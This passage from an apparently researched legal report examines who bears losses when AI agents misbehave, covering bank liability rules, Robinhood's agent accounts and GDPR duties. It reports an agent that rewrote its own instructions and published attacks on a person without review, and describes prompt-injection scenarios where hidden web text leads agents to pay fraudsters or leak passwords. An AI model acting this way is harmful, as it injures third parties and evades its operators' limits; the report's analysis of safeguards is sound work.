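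The agent's instruction file included directions to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". It also included directions not to be unpleasant or leak private information, but the agent was free to rewrite the file. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was posing as an AI at 5%. If the operator directed the attack, this was ordinary misuse and the agent's permissions matter much less.

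In the more likely version of events, the gap between the agent's powers and its limits is clear. The agent could publish anything about anyone, and no one had to read it first. The operator had given it a separate virtual machine and its own accounts, which protected the operator's private data but not Shambaugh. These safeguards are also why the agent probably had only two of Meta's three properties. An exposure calculation based on money would also have missed the danger, because the agent needed no payment card to do this harm.

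The test also points to the operator, who let the agent publish freely and told it not to ask. OpenClaw's developers made it possible for agents to rewrite their own instructions, but they did not choose this agent's task. The model providers had little chance to intervene, because the operator switched between several models so that no provider saw everything. Yao would hold the operator liable according to how much autonomy they knowingly granted and whether they ignored warning signs. Yao also thinks a developer or deployer may still bear the main liability if its system let an agent publish damaging claims without review. The case against the operator seems stronger here, but it would be of little practical use to Shambaugh unless someone could identify the operator.

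### Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard

The "Reasonable Agent" standard that Yao proposes would cover cases like this one, because it sets limits by the kind of action as well as the amount of money. It would require four things of a designer:

- **Approval gates.** Before an action that is irreversible, affects third parties, involves significant money or has legal consequences, the agent describes it and gets the user's confirmation.
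- **Openness about uncertainty.** When a user might rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, the agent shows its sources and how confident it is.
- **Grounding checks.** During long tasks, the system checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal, for example by making it renew its permissions or by limiting how many times it can use its tools.
- **Logging.** Whoever controls the system keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

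Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code already have approval rules for technical risks like running commands. The question is whether agents also stop before they accept a debt or publish an accusation. Yao adds that a single permission screen at the start does little good for an agent that runs for weeks.

This standard has the advantage that a court can check whether a gate existed by looking at the software, without needing a statistician. But having a gate does not prove that it works, as Anthropic's testers showed when most of them approved a dangerous command. Yao accepts that users may get used to the gates and that nobody has yet tested the standard in practice. The phrase "affects third parties" also needs narrowing, because nearly every email affects a third party, and an agent that asked before sending each one would save its user little time.

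### Robinhood's agentic accounts

The brokerage company Robinhood has applied some of these ideas to agents that handle real money. In May 2026 it announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a trading account and a credit card (Robinhood 2026). The agent trades from a separate account and can spend only what the customer deposits there. The customer gets a notification of each trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

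Robinhood's *Agentic Credit Card* describes a virtual card with its own number, for which customers who choose not to approve each purchase must set a monthly limit. This is a sensible design because customers can choose the constraint that suits them but can't remove both.

If a customer deposits $300 and the agent only buys ordinary shares with that money, the trading account works like the separate account in the exposure table. The service began with only shares, but Robinhood planned to add options and futures. Its disclosures warn that some options strategies can lose more than the original investment. If an agent could use them, the customer might lose more than $300.

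The limits on information are looser. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* says a connected agent can trade in only one of the customer's Robinhood accounts but can read the balances, transactions and account numbers of all of them. The page also suggests asking the agent to look at news and social sentiment, and a stranger could plant instructions in that material. If the agent can also send messages, it has all three parts of Willison's trifecta, and the separate trading account doesn't protect the data.

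In late September Robinhood began offering its own agents, built on OpenAI and Anthropic models, to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that these agents also use a dedicated account and can run a strategy overnight, and that customers can limit how much the agents trade at a time.

Reports differ on whether these agents need a customer's approval for each trade by default. Roberts describes confirmation as something users can opt into, while PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that customers approve each order unless they turn approvals off. The default matters under the mismatch test because it determines whether a customer who loses money on a trade they didn't approve had removed a constraint or Robinhood had left it out.

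According to PYMNTS, the customer bears the loss from a bad trade even with approvals off. Under Robinhood's terms for outside agents, the customer likewise assumes all risk for an agent's orders, and the company says it does not supervise, monitor or audit the agents. That position is easier to defend for software that the customer chose and Robinhood never tested than for an agent that Robinhood supplies. Roberts reports that the company likens taking an agent's suggestions, or letting it act, to asking the internet or a friend. The comparison is weak because friends don't usually place the trade, and because the brokerage supplies the agent. Roberts considers it unclear who would be legally liable.

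American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* reports that Meena Athinathan of the consulting firm Cognizant praised Robinhood's limits, but said regulators still had to agree on who is responsible when an agent fails. Chris Ward of the US bank Truist had built working agents in about ten minutes, and doubted that the bank's systems could tell their activity from his own. A bank that can't tell an agent from the customer can still cap daily transfers, but it can't set a lower cap for the agent.

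### From the gap to a payer

A mismatch shows what went wrong, but a claimant still needs a legal ground for compensation, such as negligence. A court could then treat an unnecessarily wide permission as evidence that somebody failed to take reasonable care, or treat a tighter default as the safer design that a product liability claim requires. The test is therefore most useful for deciding claims that the law already allows.

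It can be hard to tell who set a permission. If a user never changes a default, it is fairer to treat it as the designer's choice, because many users won't know the setting exists. A user who deliberately changes a setting has made their own choice, but that choice may explain only part of the loss.

For example, a company sets its agent's default spending limit at $500 a month, and a user raises it to $5,000. Hidden text on a web page then leads the agent to waste $4,000. The company could argue that it should pay only $500, because the default limit would have stopped the loss there. But the higher limit only increased the loss, which happened because the agent was vulnerable to hidden text. A court might reasonably make the company pay some of the other $3,500 too, particularly if it encouraged users to raise the limit without mentioning the danger.

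The bank and the merchant may also have been able to stop the payments. A party should not have to pay merely because it could have set a limit. The court also has to ask whether that party had a duty to act, what it knew, and how much the limit would have cost.

### What tighter limits cost

A limit can be set too low. Suppose that each year one user in 1,000 has an agent go badly wrong and lose everything within its reach. With $12,000 in the account, the expected loss is $12 per user. A $300 cap reduces that to $0.30, but if the user then has to make six larger purchases a year by hand, each taking $2 of time, the total cost is $12.30. A $1,000 cap that blocks only one purchase a year costs $3, made up of $1 in expected losses and $2 in time.

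On these invented numbers, the $300 cap is slightly worse than no cap, and the $1,000 cap is much better than either. But the comparison treats a small chance of losing $12,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of $12, and most people would pay more than that to avoid losing their savings. A designer also can't choose one ideal limit for everybody, since a user who books flights needs a higher one than a user who orders groceries.

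Users therefore need some freedom to change an agent's limits, and some will turn them off. Under Yao's test of an informed and specific choice, a user who raises a cap for one hotel booking bears more responsibility than one who taps "allow everything" during set-up. A designer can help by making the higher limit expire after the booking.

No designer can close every gap, because a user might ignore the separate account and type their main card number into a shop's website for the agent to use. If the company had offered an easy, safer option and clearly warned against this, the user would have a weak claim to recover the part of the loss that the separate account would have prevented.

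## Who bears the loss when an agent spends or moves money

A customer who finds $900 missing after using an agent will usually complain to the bank first. If the customer didn't authorise the payment, the bank normally has to return most or all of the money, even if it did nothing wrong. If the customer did authorise it, the bank owes nothing, and the customer has to pursue the merchant or the agent company. A bank refund can take a couple of weeks, whereas a negligence claim over $900 may never be worth bringing, so whether the payment was authorised often decides who bears the loss.

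### How Regulation E protects a bank account

In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its detailed rules, known as Regulation E, govern electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. They cover debit card purchases, automatic bill payments and transfers through apps such as Zelle, but not credit cards, business accounts or most wire transfers.

A transfer is unauthorised only if a person other than the customer initiated it, that person had no actual authority to do so, and the customer received no benefit from it. The last condition can defeat a claim over a bad purchase. If an agent orders the wrong television and the shop delivers it to the customer's home, the bank can argue that the customer benefited.

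If a customer gave someone a card, code or other means of access, that person's transfers do not count as unauthorised until the customer tells the bank to stop accepting them. The official interpretation of Regulation E applies this exception to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority given. A father who lends his son a debit card for $40 of groceries therefore bears the whole loss if the son spends $400. The exception does not cover a person who obtained the card or code by fraud or robbery.

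When a transfer is unauthorised and involved a lost or stolen card or login, the customer's share depends on how quickly they report it:

| When the customer reports | Most the customer can owe |
|---|---|
| Within two business days of learning of the loss or theft | $50 |
| Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing an unauthorised transfer | $500 |
| After those 60 days | Up to $500, plus every later transfer that a report in time would have prevented |

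Suppose a thief steals a bank login that an agent had stored. The thief takes $400 before the end of the second business day after the customer learns of the theft, $700 over the next few weeks, and $3,000 after the 60 days have passed. A customer who reports the theft within the two days owes $50. One who reports it after the $700 is taken but before the $3,000 is taken owes $500. One who reports it only after the last transfer owes $3,500 of the $4,100, provided the bank shows that an earlier report would have stopped the later transfers.

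Carelessness does not raise these Regulation E limits. A customer who writes a PIN on the back of the card owes no more than one who memorised it. Under comparative fault, by contrast, a court might put 30% of the loss on the customer for the same mistake. But the limits apply only if the transfer was unauthorised. A customer owes little if a thief finds a password they left out, but can bear the whole loss if they deliberately gave it to someone who then misused it.

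The Act also requires the bank to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised. The bank generally has ten business days to investigate, or 45 days if it provisionally credits the money. A customer who sues and wins can recover legal fees as well as the loss. No agreement between a customer and a bank can waive rights under the Act, which became important when banks rewrote their terms in late 2026.

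### Whether software can be the "person" given access

Congress wrote the exception with human helpers in mind. Regulation E defines a person as a natural person or an organisation, and an AI agent is neither. A customer might therefore argue that giving a password to software is not giving it to a person, so the exception does not apply.

The difficulty is that an unauthorised transfer also has to come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent is not a person and nobody else was involved, the transfer fails the first condition, and the customer never gets as far as the exception. A court could fill the gap in two ways:

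- It could treat the agent as the customer's tool, much as American law on electronic contracts does. The customer would then have made the transfer, and it would be authorised.
- It could treat the agent company as the person who received the password. This makes some sense if the company stores the password and runs the agent on its own servers, but less if the customer runs free software on a home computer. The exception would then apply, and the customer would be liable until they told the bank to stop.

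Under both routes, the customer bears the cost of the agent's own mistakes. The argument that software is not a person probably doesn't help customers with this kind of loss.

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026), from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade body for retail banks, takes a similar but more cautious view. It warns that the federal cap on liability may not apply when agents are involved, and that agents' mistakes could be costly for consumers. No court or regulator appears to have tested the exception on an AI agent, according to the Korean news article *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026), which draws on TechCrunch and other American outlets.

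Some lawyers for banks are less confident that customers will bear these losses. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks "may unwittingly find themselves underwriting the risk" of agents' mistakes. The law firm points out that banks can be liable for "errors", which include unauthorised transfers and "incorrect" ones. A customer might call a payment "incorrect" because the agent got it wrong. The argument looks weak when the bank sent the exact amount it was told to send to the right account, because the bank itself made no error.

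Regulation E also has a little-used rule that could require an agent company to refund customers. A company that issues its own means of access to a customer's bank account, without an agreement with the bank, takes on most of a bank's duties, including refunds. An agent company might fall under this rule if it gives customers a new way to order transfers, but probably not if it only stores a password. The rule would change who has to give refunds but not which transfers count as unauthorised, so it would help customers mainly in cases of theft.

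### Credit cards

Federal law caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, even if the cardholder reports it late, but the exception for helpers is at least as wide. A purchase is unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A merchant who receives valid card details from an agent has some reason to think the cardholder approved. The official commentary also applies the same rule to family members and co-workers who overspend. A cardholder whose agent spends $400 instead of $40 will therefore usually owe the $400.

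Credit cards are still safer in practice than debit cards, because a credit cardholder can dispute a bill before paying it, while a debit card customer has to get back money that has already left the account. Credit cardholders can also dispute charges for goods that a merchant failed to deliver as agreed. That right does not help the family whose agent booked the wrong weekend, because the airline delivered what the agent ordered.

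Card networks protect customers more than the law requires. According to the Consumer Bankers Association, they promise that cardholders will owe nothing for unauthorised transactions on debit or credit cards, and they offer extra rights to reverse a charge. The fees that merchants pay to accept cards fund these protections. Customers are therefore safer when an agent pays by card than when it logs in to the bank and sends a transfer, even if the money comes from the same account.

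### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the form agreed with the bank. Otherwise, the bank must refund the money by the end of the next business day, unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer has 13 months to report the payment and may have to bear up to €50 of the loss after a theft. The UK kept these rules after leaving the EU, but with a limit of £35.

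The European rules differ from the American ones in two main ways. European customers lose their protection if they were grossly negligent, for example by not keeping their login details safe. A bank could argue that pasting a password into an unknown company's agent is grossly negligent, though the term means more than ordinary carelessness. The second difference usually favours customers. Banks must normally confirm an online payment with two separate checks, such as a phone and a fingerprint, and show the customer the amount and the recipient. If a bank skips a check that the law required, the customer bears none of the loss unless they acted fraudulently.

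Companies can obtain a licence to start payments from customers' bank accounts. If a licensed company causes an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer and then recovers the money from that company. This is a useful model for agents because the customer does not have to work out which company failed. It does not help if the company behind the agent has no licence and uses the customer's password.

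British banks must also refund many customers who were tricked into making a payment themselves, which American law generally does not require. Since October 2024, they have had to return up to £85,000 for a bank transfer obtained by fraud, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. The scheme covers consumers who were deceived by a fraudster, but it isn't clear whether it also applies when the fraudster deceives a consumer's AI agent. In November 2025, EU legislators reached a deal on replacement rules that would require refunds when a fraudster impersonates the customer's bank. Banks could then recover the money from an online platform that knew about fraudulent content and left it up.

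Consumer law separately lets buyers undo some bad purchases. In the EU and the UK, shoppers have 14 days to return many goods bought online without giving a reason, so an agent that buys the wrong television mostly causes inconvenience. The right does not cover flights or hotel bookings for particular dates, where a wrong choice can be expensive.

### Four losses under these rules

The rules are fairly clear when the customer's instruction was vague or a thief used a stolen login, but much less clear in the cases between. The table assumes that the customer gave the agent access to the account or card.

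| What happened | US bank account | US credit card | EU and UK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misread a vague instruction | Customer pays | Customer pays, unless the merchant delivered something else | Customer pays, but can return many goods |
| The agent ignored a clear instruction | Customer probably pays until they tell the bank to stop | Customer probably pays | Unsettled; depends on what the customer consented to |
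| Hidden text led the agent to pay a fraudster | Disputed; customer probably pays | Disputed, though the card company may choose to refund | Disputed, unless the customer approved the payment |
| A thief used a login stolen from the agent | Bank pays above the $50 or $500 limit | Card company usually pays everything | Bank pays above €50 or £35, unless the customer was grossly negligent |

Suppose a user gives a vague instruction, such as to book a hotel "somewhere near the beach", and the agent books one 40 minutes away. The user authorised a booking, and payment law was not designed to settle whether the agent chose a good hotel.

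A customer who told an agent "ask me before buying anything" did not, in the everyday sense, authorise a purchase it made without asking. That matters little under Regulation E, since the father in the earlier example had also given a clear limit. The customer would have a better argument if they had never given the agent access to the account. For example, an agent with access only to email might find a bank password in an old message and use it. It would be hard to say that the customer had given the agent company access to the bank account.

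Suppose a fraudster uses hidden text to make a customer's agent transfer money. The bank can argue that the agent used access the customer had given it and simply exceeded its authority. The customer can reply that the fraudster, to whom they gave no access, really initiated the transfer. The closest comparison is an ordinary scam, which favours the bank. If a fraudster tricks a son into paying with his father's card, the son has still made the payment. The answer probably changes if the hidden text makes the agent reveal the password and the fraudster then logs in, because the fraudster has then made the transfer using details obtained by fraud. Two almost identical attacks could therefore have opposite results, depending on whether the agent sends the money or the password.

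The customer's position is strongest when a thief steals their login from the agent company, because the customer gave access to the company but not to the thief. In guidance from 2021, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation E, treated a transfer as unauthorised when a hacker had obtained the customer's details from a third party.

In the second and third cases, a customer should tell the bank, not just the agent company, as soon as they notice a problem, because under the exception only notice to the bank ends the customer's liability for what the agent does next. Changing the password is also sensible, since the bank may be unable to distinguish the agent's activity from the customer's.

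### The banks' white paper and the consumer side's reply

The Consumer Bankers Association published its white paper in January 2026, after a two-day symposium with banks, technology companies, merchants, regulators and consumer groups. It identifies the main legal difficulty. Customers take part in an ordinary online payment at the moment of authorisation, but they authorise an agent's payments in advance by setting conditions, such as "find and buy the best laptop under $500". The bank sees the payment but not the conditions.

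According to the paper, the 1978 Act gave people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. But the paper describes new federal legislation as unlikely in the short term and perhaps unnecessary. It suggests that the industry could write private rules for everyone involved, including agent developers, as the card networks did for cards.

The association's members have an obvious interest in this conclusion, because banks would probably be the first to pay under any law that extended refunds to agents' mistakes. The paper's account of the law is still useful, partly because it openly describes the gap in customers' protection.

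It also describes a danger from the new payment systems that crypto platforms and AI companies are building outside the card networks. These systems may charge merchants less and protect customers less, and an agent looking for the lowest price might choose one. Suppose a shop offers $3 off a $200 pair of headphones for payment in a stablecoin, a digital token that tracks the dollar. An agent told to minimise the price would take the offer, and its user would lose the right to reverse the charge without knowing there had been a choice.

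Consumer groups generally want the protection in legislation. The National Consumer Law Center, which took part in the symposium, has long argued that Regulation E leaves out too many fraud victims. It supported the Protecting Consumers from Payment Scams Act, a 2024 bill that would have covered payments customers were tricked into making and split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. Congress did not pass it. On this view, the gap for agents is a new case of an old problem, because the law that protects people from thieves who take their money doesn't cover thieves who persuade someone to send it.

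The dispute over private rules is about who can enforce them. The card networks' promise of zero liability shows that private protection can be generous, but the networks wrote that promise and can change it. A federal right gives the customer a deadline, a burden of proof on the bank and a claim in court. Card customers had both kinds of protection, because the networks' promise supplemented a legal cap on losses. There may be no such cap for losses caused by agents' mistakes.

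### How banks shut agents out in autumn 2026

This was mostly a theoretical matter until Meta launched its personal assistant, Muse, in September 2026. Within weeks the largest American banks had begun to restrict such agents. Albu (2026), in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*, describes what each bank announced in mid-October:

- JPMorgan Chase said it would block outside agents from client accounts until it had built its own protective tools. It cited the risk of "rogue agents".
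- Bank of America limited agents' access to deposits while it worked out who would be liable for payments they authorised. It wanted a human to approve money leaving an account.
- Citi did not allow outside agents to log in or carry out transactions. Customers could still share read-only information through certain approved providers.

According to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), the common position is to let agents see accounts but not move money on their own. This follows the principle of least privilege, since a leaked balance usually does less damage than an emptied account.

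The restrictions did not keep every agent out. On 22 October Axios reported that major banks were detecting outside agents inside customers' accounts. The next day, CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* explained that in many cases customers had given an agent their username and password. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that some agents had attempted transactions. On 27 October Bank of America asked customers not to share their passwords with AI assistants, according to 송.

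In November the banks moved from blocking agents to deciding who would bear the losses caused by those that got through. Citi (2026) added a section to its online user agreement that cautions customers against using outside agents at all. If a customer gives an agent access, Citi treats whatever it does as authorised and accepts no duty to check whether it followed its instructions. The customer is responsible for misread instructions, unintended actions and actions beyond the authority given, "except as otherwise permitted under applicable law".

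Under the same section, if the login details leak from the agent to other people, Citi will also treat what those people do as authorised by the customer. That would include anything done by a thief who got the details by hacking the agent's company. Citi told reporters that it wanted customers to understand the risks of sharing their login details and to know that they were responsible for activity through outside agents.

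Other banks followed within days. 송 reports that PNC changed its terms on 18 November and that Citizens warned customers by email that week that they would be responsible for everything an AI assistant did. Wells Fargo's new terms took effect on 24 November. Faisal's *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (2026) quotes them as treating an agent's instructions as "initiated and authorized directly by you". Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* uses softer wording, saying that the bank "may" treat such requests as the customer's and may block some tools. According to The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026), the Wells Fargo terms apply even if the agent exceeds its limits, unless a consumer protection law provides otherwise. JPMorgan's terms of use, quoted in PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk*, contain similar language and also require an agent to answer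 truthfully if asked whether it is a human.

These terms apply the user-conduct test very crudely. A customer who lets an agent in is answerable for everything that follows, whether they gave an untested program control of their savings or chose a reputable agent, told it to ask first, and watched it closely. The terms also don't account for the bank's own conduct. If a bank detects an unapproved agent in an account on Monday and lets it send $5,000 to a stranger on Tuesday, the bank arguably had a better chance than the customer to prevent the loss.

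Even some bankers think customers should not be the only ones to pay. PNC's chief executive, Bill Demchak, has said that AI developers must bear responsibility for transactions that go wrong, according to The Korea Daily. A bank can't impose that responsibility through its customer agreement, because the developer is not a party to it.

### Whether the new terms can be enforced

The obvious objection to these terms is that they violate the waiver ban. A bank might reply that the terms waive no rights and only record what the customer authorised. That reply works for the agent's own mistakes, where the exception for helpers probably puts the loss on the customer anyway, so the new terms may add little to the law there.

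Defining transfers as authorised by contract works badly when a login is stolen. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act protects customers against transfers made without their actual authority, and a customer whose details were stolen has not authorised the thief in any ordinary sense. If a contract could declare otherwise, every bank could define all transfers as authorised, and the Act's ban on waivers would be pointless. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2021 guidance, a bank can't rely on a very similar clause, one that removes Regulation E's protection because the customer shared account information with a third party. The guidance does not bind courts, but it supports the natural reading of the Act.

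Citi's wording makes the leak clause look particularly open to challenge. The agreement makes an exception for applicable law in the sentence about the agent's errors but not in the sentence about leaked details. The waiver ban applies whether or not the agreement mentions it, so the omission should not change the result in court, but it could easily mislead a customer.

Citi's *Terms & Conditions*, an older version of its online agreement without the section on agents, already had a similar clause, under which the bank would consider any access with valid codes "duly authorized". Read literally, that includes access by any thief who guesses a password. But consumers kept their rights under Regulation E despite that clause, and they should also keep them despite the clause on leaks.

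An unenforceable term can still cost customers money. A customer who reads in the agreement that they authorised the thief may not complain, and Regulation E's protection weakens with delay. If they learn the law four months later, they may have lost the right to recover the later transfers. The terms may also affect how a bank's staff handle complaints, since most disputes never reach a court.

Regulators at first seemed to support the banks. Albu reports that they privately welcomed the October restrictions, although officials thought the law might need to be clearer about how customers authorise agents and who is liable when something goes wrong. Blocking an agent is easier to defend than letting it in and charging the customer for what it does, and the November terms drew a different response. In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported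 that regulators were examining the banks' liability policies. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks were unfairly shifting these losses to customers.

California has some room to act because the federal Act allows states to give consumers stronger protection. But national banks often argue that federal banking law overrides state rules, so any order against them could lead to a long dispute. The state would have a stronger case if it relied on the federal waiver ban than if it tried to make banks pay for agents' mistakes when federal law leaves the loss with the customer.

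### The banks' interest in keeping deposits

Banks have good security reasons to keep unknown software out of accounts, and they also have a commercial one. Many customers leave money in accounts that pay almost no interest because moving it is a nuisance, and an agent could move it for them overnight.

In a report that Albu describes, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo puts the average rate on American checking accounts at 0.1% and warns that agents could move cash into accounts paying between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns $10 a year at the average rate and could earn at least $330 in one of those accounts. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings.

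The economist also warned of wider harm, because banks use these cheap deposits to fund lending. That might justify some regulatory attention, but it isn't a reason to make a customer pay for a hacker's transfer. The banks' security argument would be more convincing if they applied it equally to all agents. Colliander (2026), in *Bankerna*, notes that the large banks tightened their terms while building their own AI assistants, and Citi's new section expressly excludes AI tools that Citi provides.

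That distinction is defensible because Citi can test its own tools, limit what they do and see exactly what happened when they fail, and it can't do any of this with a stranger's agent. But the bank may also have a commercial reason to prefer its own assistant, which is unlikely to move a customer's savings to a competitor. A sensible compromise would let outside agents connect through a separate channel that identifies them, with a low transfer limit and human approval for new recipients. The bank could then control the risk without deciding which company's agent the customer may use. If it still refused, a commercial motive would look more likely.

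### Companies that take on some of the risk

Other payment companies have treated agents as an opportunity. American Express offers protection for purchases made by agents, taking on some of the risk that the banks' terms leave with customers. Such protection can cover the loss that the law does not, when nothing was stolen but the agent bought the wrong thing.

A card company can afford such a promise more easily than a bank can. Suppose an agent gets one purchase in 200 wrong, the average purchase is $80, and merchants take back half of the mistakes. The remaining mistakes cost $80 × 1/400, or 20 cents per purchase. A 2% merchant fee brings in $1.60 per purchase, though the companies involved share it and have other costs. A bank transfer usually brings in no comparable fee, and one bad transfer can empty the account. The difference between American Express and Citi may therefore reflect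 how they earn money as much as how they regard their customers.

Any such promise is open to abuse, because a customer who regrets a purchase can blame the agent. The card company will therefore probably cover only agents that can show what the customer asked for. It may also exclude expensive cases, such as nonrefundable travel. Because the promise is voluntary and covers only what its terms include, customers should check those terms before relying on it.

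OpenAI's approval screen in ChatGPT Wallet prevents some mistakes, but users may not expect that approving a purchase also weakens their legal grounds for disputing it. Someone who used Face ID to approve flights for the wrong weekend can hardly tell the card company that the purchase was unauthorised. That is fair if users read the screen, but if most of them tap through it, as most of Anthropic's testers did with a dangerous command, the approval step mainly produces evidence against them.

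When a user is not paying attention, Robinhood's separate account for agents limits the damage better than Wallet's approval screen. The screen is better at catching a single wrong purchase within the limit. Neither company promises refunds for an agent's bad choices. That will matter more if OpenAI lets users delegate whole categories of purchases, as it expects to, because users would then bear the cost of purchases they had never seen.

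## Who answers when an agent exposes or misuses personal data

A leak of personal data is harder to undo than a waste of money, which a refund can restore. A company that leaks a medical record can delete its own copy but can't retrieve the copies that strangers have made.

The victim is often someone who never used the agent. A mailbox contains messages from relatives, colleagues and perhaps clients, and its owner can connect it to an agent without asking any of them. According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), these correspondents probably don't know that an agent may read their messages. They can't change the agent's settings, and may never find out about a leak.

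The loss is also hard to price when a thief takes personal data rather than money. Most people whose home address is stolen lose nothing they could show a court, but someone hiding from a violent former partner may have to move.

### Who decides why and how to use the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK has kept with some changes, assigns duties by role. A controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf. The controller has most of the duties, including finding a legal ground for using the data and telling people about it.

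A person may set an agent's goal without anyone choosing the steps it takes. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reschedule every client meeting affected by a new travel policy. The agent may search calendars, query other systems and write to clients, using personal data each time without a human decision.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide for organisations from Spain's data protection agency (AEPD), classes agents as a means of processing data, so an agent cannot itself be the controller. Responsibility stays with whoever sets the purposes and essential means of the processing, as Inside Privacy's *Spanish Supervisory Authority Issues Detailed Guidance on Agentic AI and GDPR Compliance* explains.

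The AEPD suggests imagining that people did the AI agent's job. If a company hires a travel agency to book its employees' trips, the company is the controller and the agency is a processor. The roles should be the same if the agency is a piece of software.

This comparison works less well for consumers, who decide much less than a company hiring a travel agency. European guidelines from 2021 reserve certain choices for the controller, such as which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. A user who says "find a date for dinner with Anna" has chosen a purpose. But the agent company may have decided that the agent can search three years of messages, remember what it finds and send the text to a particular model developer. In that case, the company looks like a controller too, at least jointly with the user.

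The company's role is clearest when it uses the data for its own purposes. The Data Protection Commission disclosed on 4 December that several companies had planned to train their models on data that agents and similar tools took from private messages. The companies dropped the plans after the regulator told them that such training breaks the GDPR. A user who asks an agent to arrange a dinner date has not asked for this training, so the company alone would have been the controller.

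| Situation | The user's role | The agent company's role |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has an agent sort family emails | Exempt | Controller if it decides what the agent reads and keeps; otherwise processor |
| A therapist has an agent arrange appointments with clients | Controller | Usually processor |
| The company trains its model on users' messages | None | Controller |
| Someone runs free agent software at home and has it post a neighbour's details publicly | Probably controller | None, if no company handles the data |

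Whether the company is a controller or a processor matters for people like Anna. A user can consent to the use of their own data but not hers, so a controller needs another legal ground. This is often a "legitimate interest", which means the company must show that it needs the data and that Anna's rights do not outweigh its reasons. If she has written about an illness, a legitimate interest is not enough, and the controller will usually need her explicit consent. An agent company can hardly ask everyone who has written to its users for consent, so it has a strong reason to argue that it is only a processor following instructions.

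### When the household exemption protects the user

The GDPR does not apply to an individual's purely personal or household activities. Someone who has an agent plan a birthday party therefore has no duties under it, even if the agent reads a lot about the guests.

In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption did not cover a Swedish church volunteer's web page about colleagues, which mentioned one colleague's foot injury, because the page was open to an unlimited audience. In *Ryneš* (2014), it ruled the same way on a home security camera that also filmed the street. A user who has an agent post about a neighbour would probably lose the exemption. So would the therapist, whose use of the agent is professional.

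Neither case settles what happens when a user asks for a private summary and the agent publishes it on its own initiative. It would be fairer to still apply the exemption, because the user's own activity was domestic. A court might decide otherwise if the user had knowingly let the agent publish without review, as the operator of MJ Rathbun did.

The exemption does not protect the agent company. According to its recitals, the GDPR still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for household activities. But if the company were only a processor and the user were exempt, nobody would have a controller's duties towards Anna. That is a good reason for courts to treat companies that run consumer agents as controllers. An exempt user may still face a claim under national privacy or confidentiality law.

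### What the agent company has to build

Controllers and processors must both keep data secure, to a standard that fits the risk. Controllers must also practise data protection by design and by default, which means building limits on data use into the product and making its default settings protective.

The AEPD takes this to mean that an agent should collect only the data its task strictly requires and should not remember unnecessary data by default. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) similarly says in *Data protection and privacy risks* that an organisation should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful in the future. The ICO compares this to the principle of least privilege.

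The AEPD also adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two and concludes that nobody should allow an agent with all three risky properties to answer emails unsupervised. It treats the rule as a minimum, because an agent can follow the rule and still use far more data than it needs.

Some people the ICO consulted prefer to give agents broad access from the start, because context makes an agent more useful. For example, an agent that can't read old emails won't know that a friend is vegetarian. But a company could use the same argument to justify letting an agent read everything, by defining the agent's purpose as helping with whatever comes up. The ICO lists such broad purposes among the new risks of agents. If permissions expired after each task, the agent could read older messages only when a task required them.

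Neither regulator wants to leave the problem to users. The AEPD warns of a temptation to blame the human supervisor for failures that began with the design. The ICO doubts that members of the public know enough to govern an agent without help, and concludes that suppliers must make sure their systems suit their customers. In October 2026 the AEPD also advised users to set clear limits, avoid permanent authorisations, and review the agent's memory and history, according to Europa Press' *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026).

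The AEPD's guide and the ICO's report do not set rules for consumer agents. The guide leaves out domestic use, and the ICO describes its report as early thinking rather than guidance or formal expectations. A company that ignores them does not automatically break the law, but it would find it harder to argue that it had no warning.

### Compensation in Europe

Anyone who suffers damage from a breach of the GDPR can claim compensation, whether or not they used the agent. The claim can cover distress, and the victim can recover the full amount from any controller or processor that shares responsibility for the damage.

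The Court of Justice made such claims easier in 2023, after hackers stole data about millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. It ruled that the controller has to prove its security was appropriate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage. Putting the burden of proof on the controller helps people whose data an agent leaks, because they can't inspect the company's systems. But a leak alone does not prove that the security was inadequate, and a purely hypothetical risk of misuse does not count as damage.

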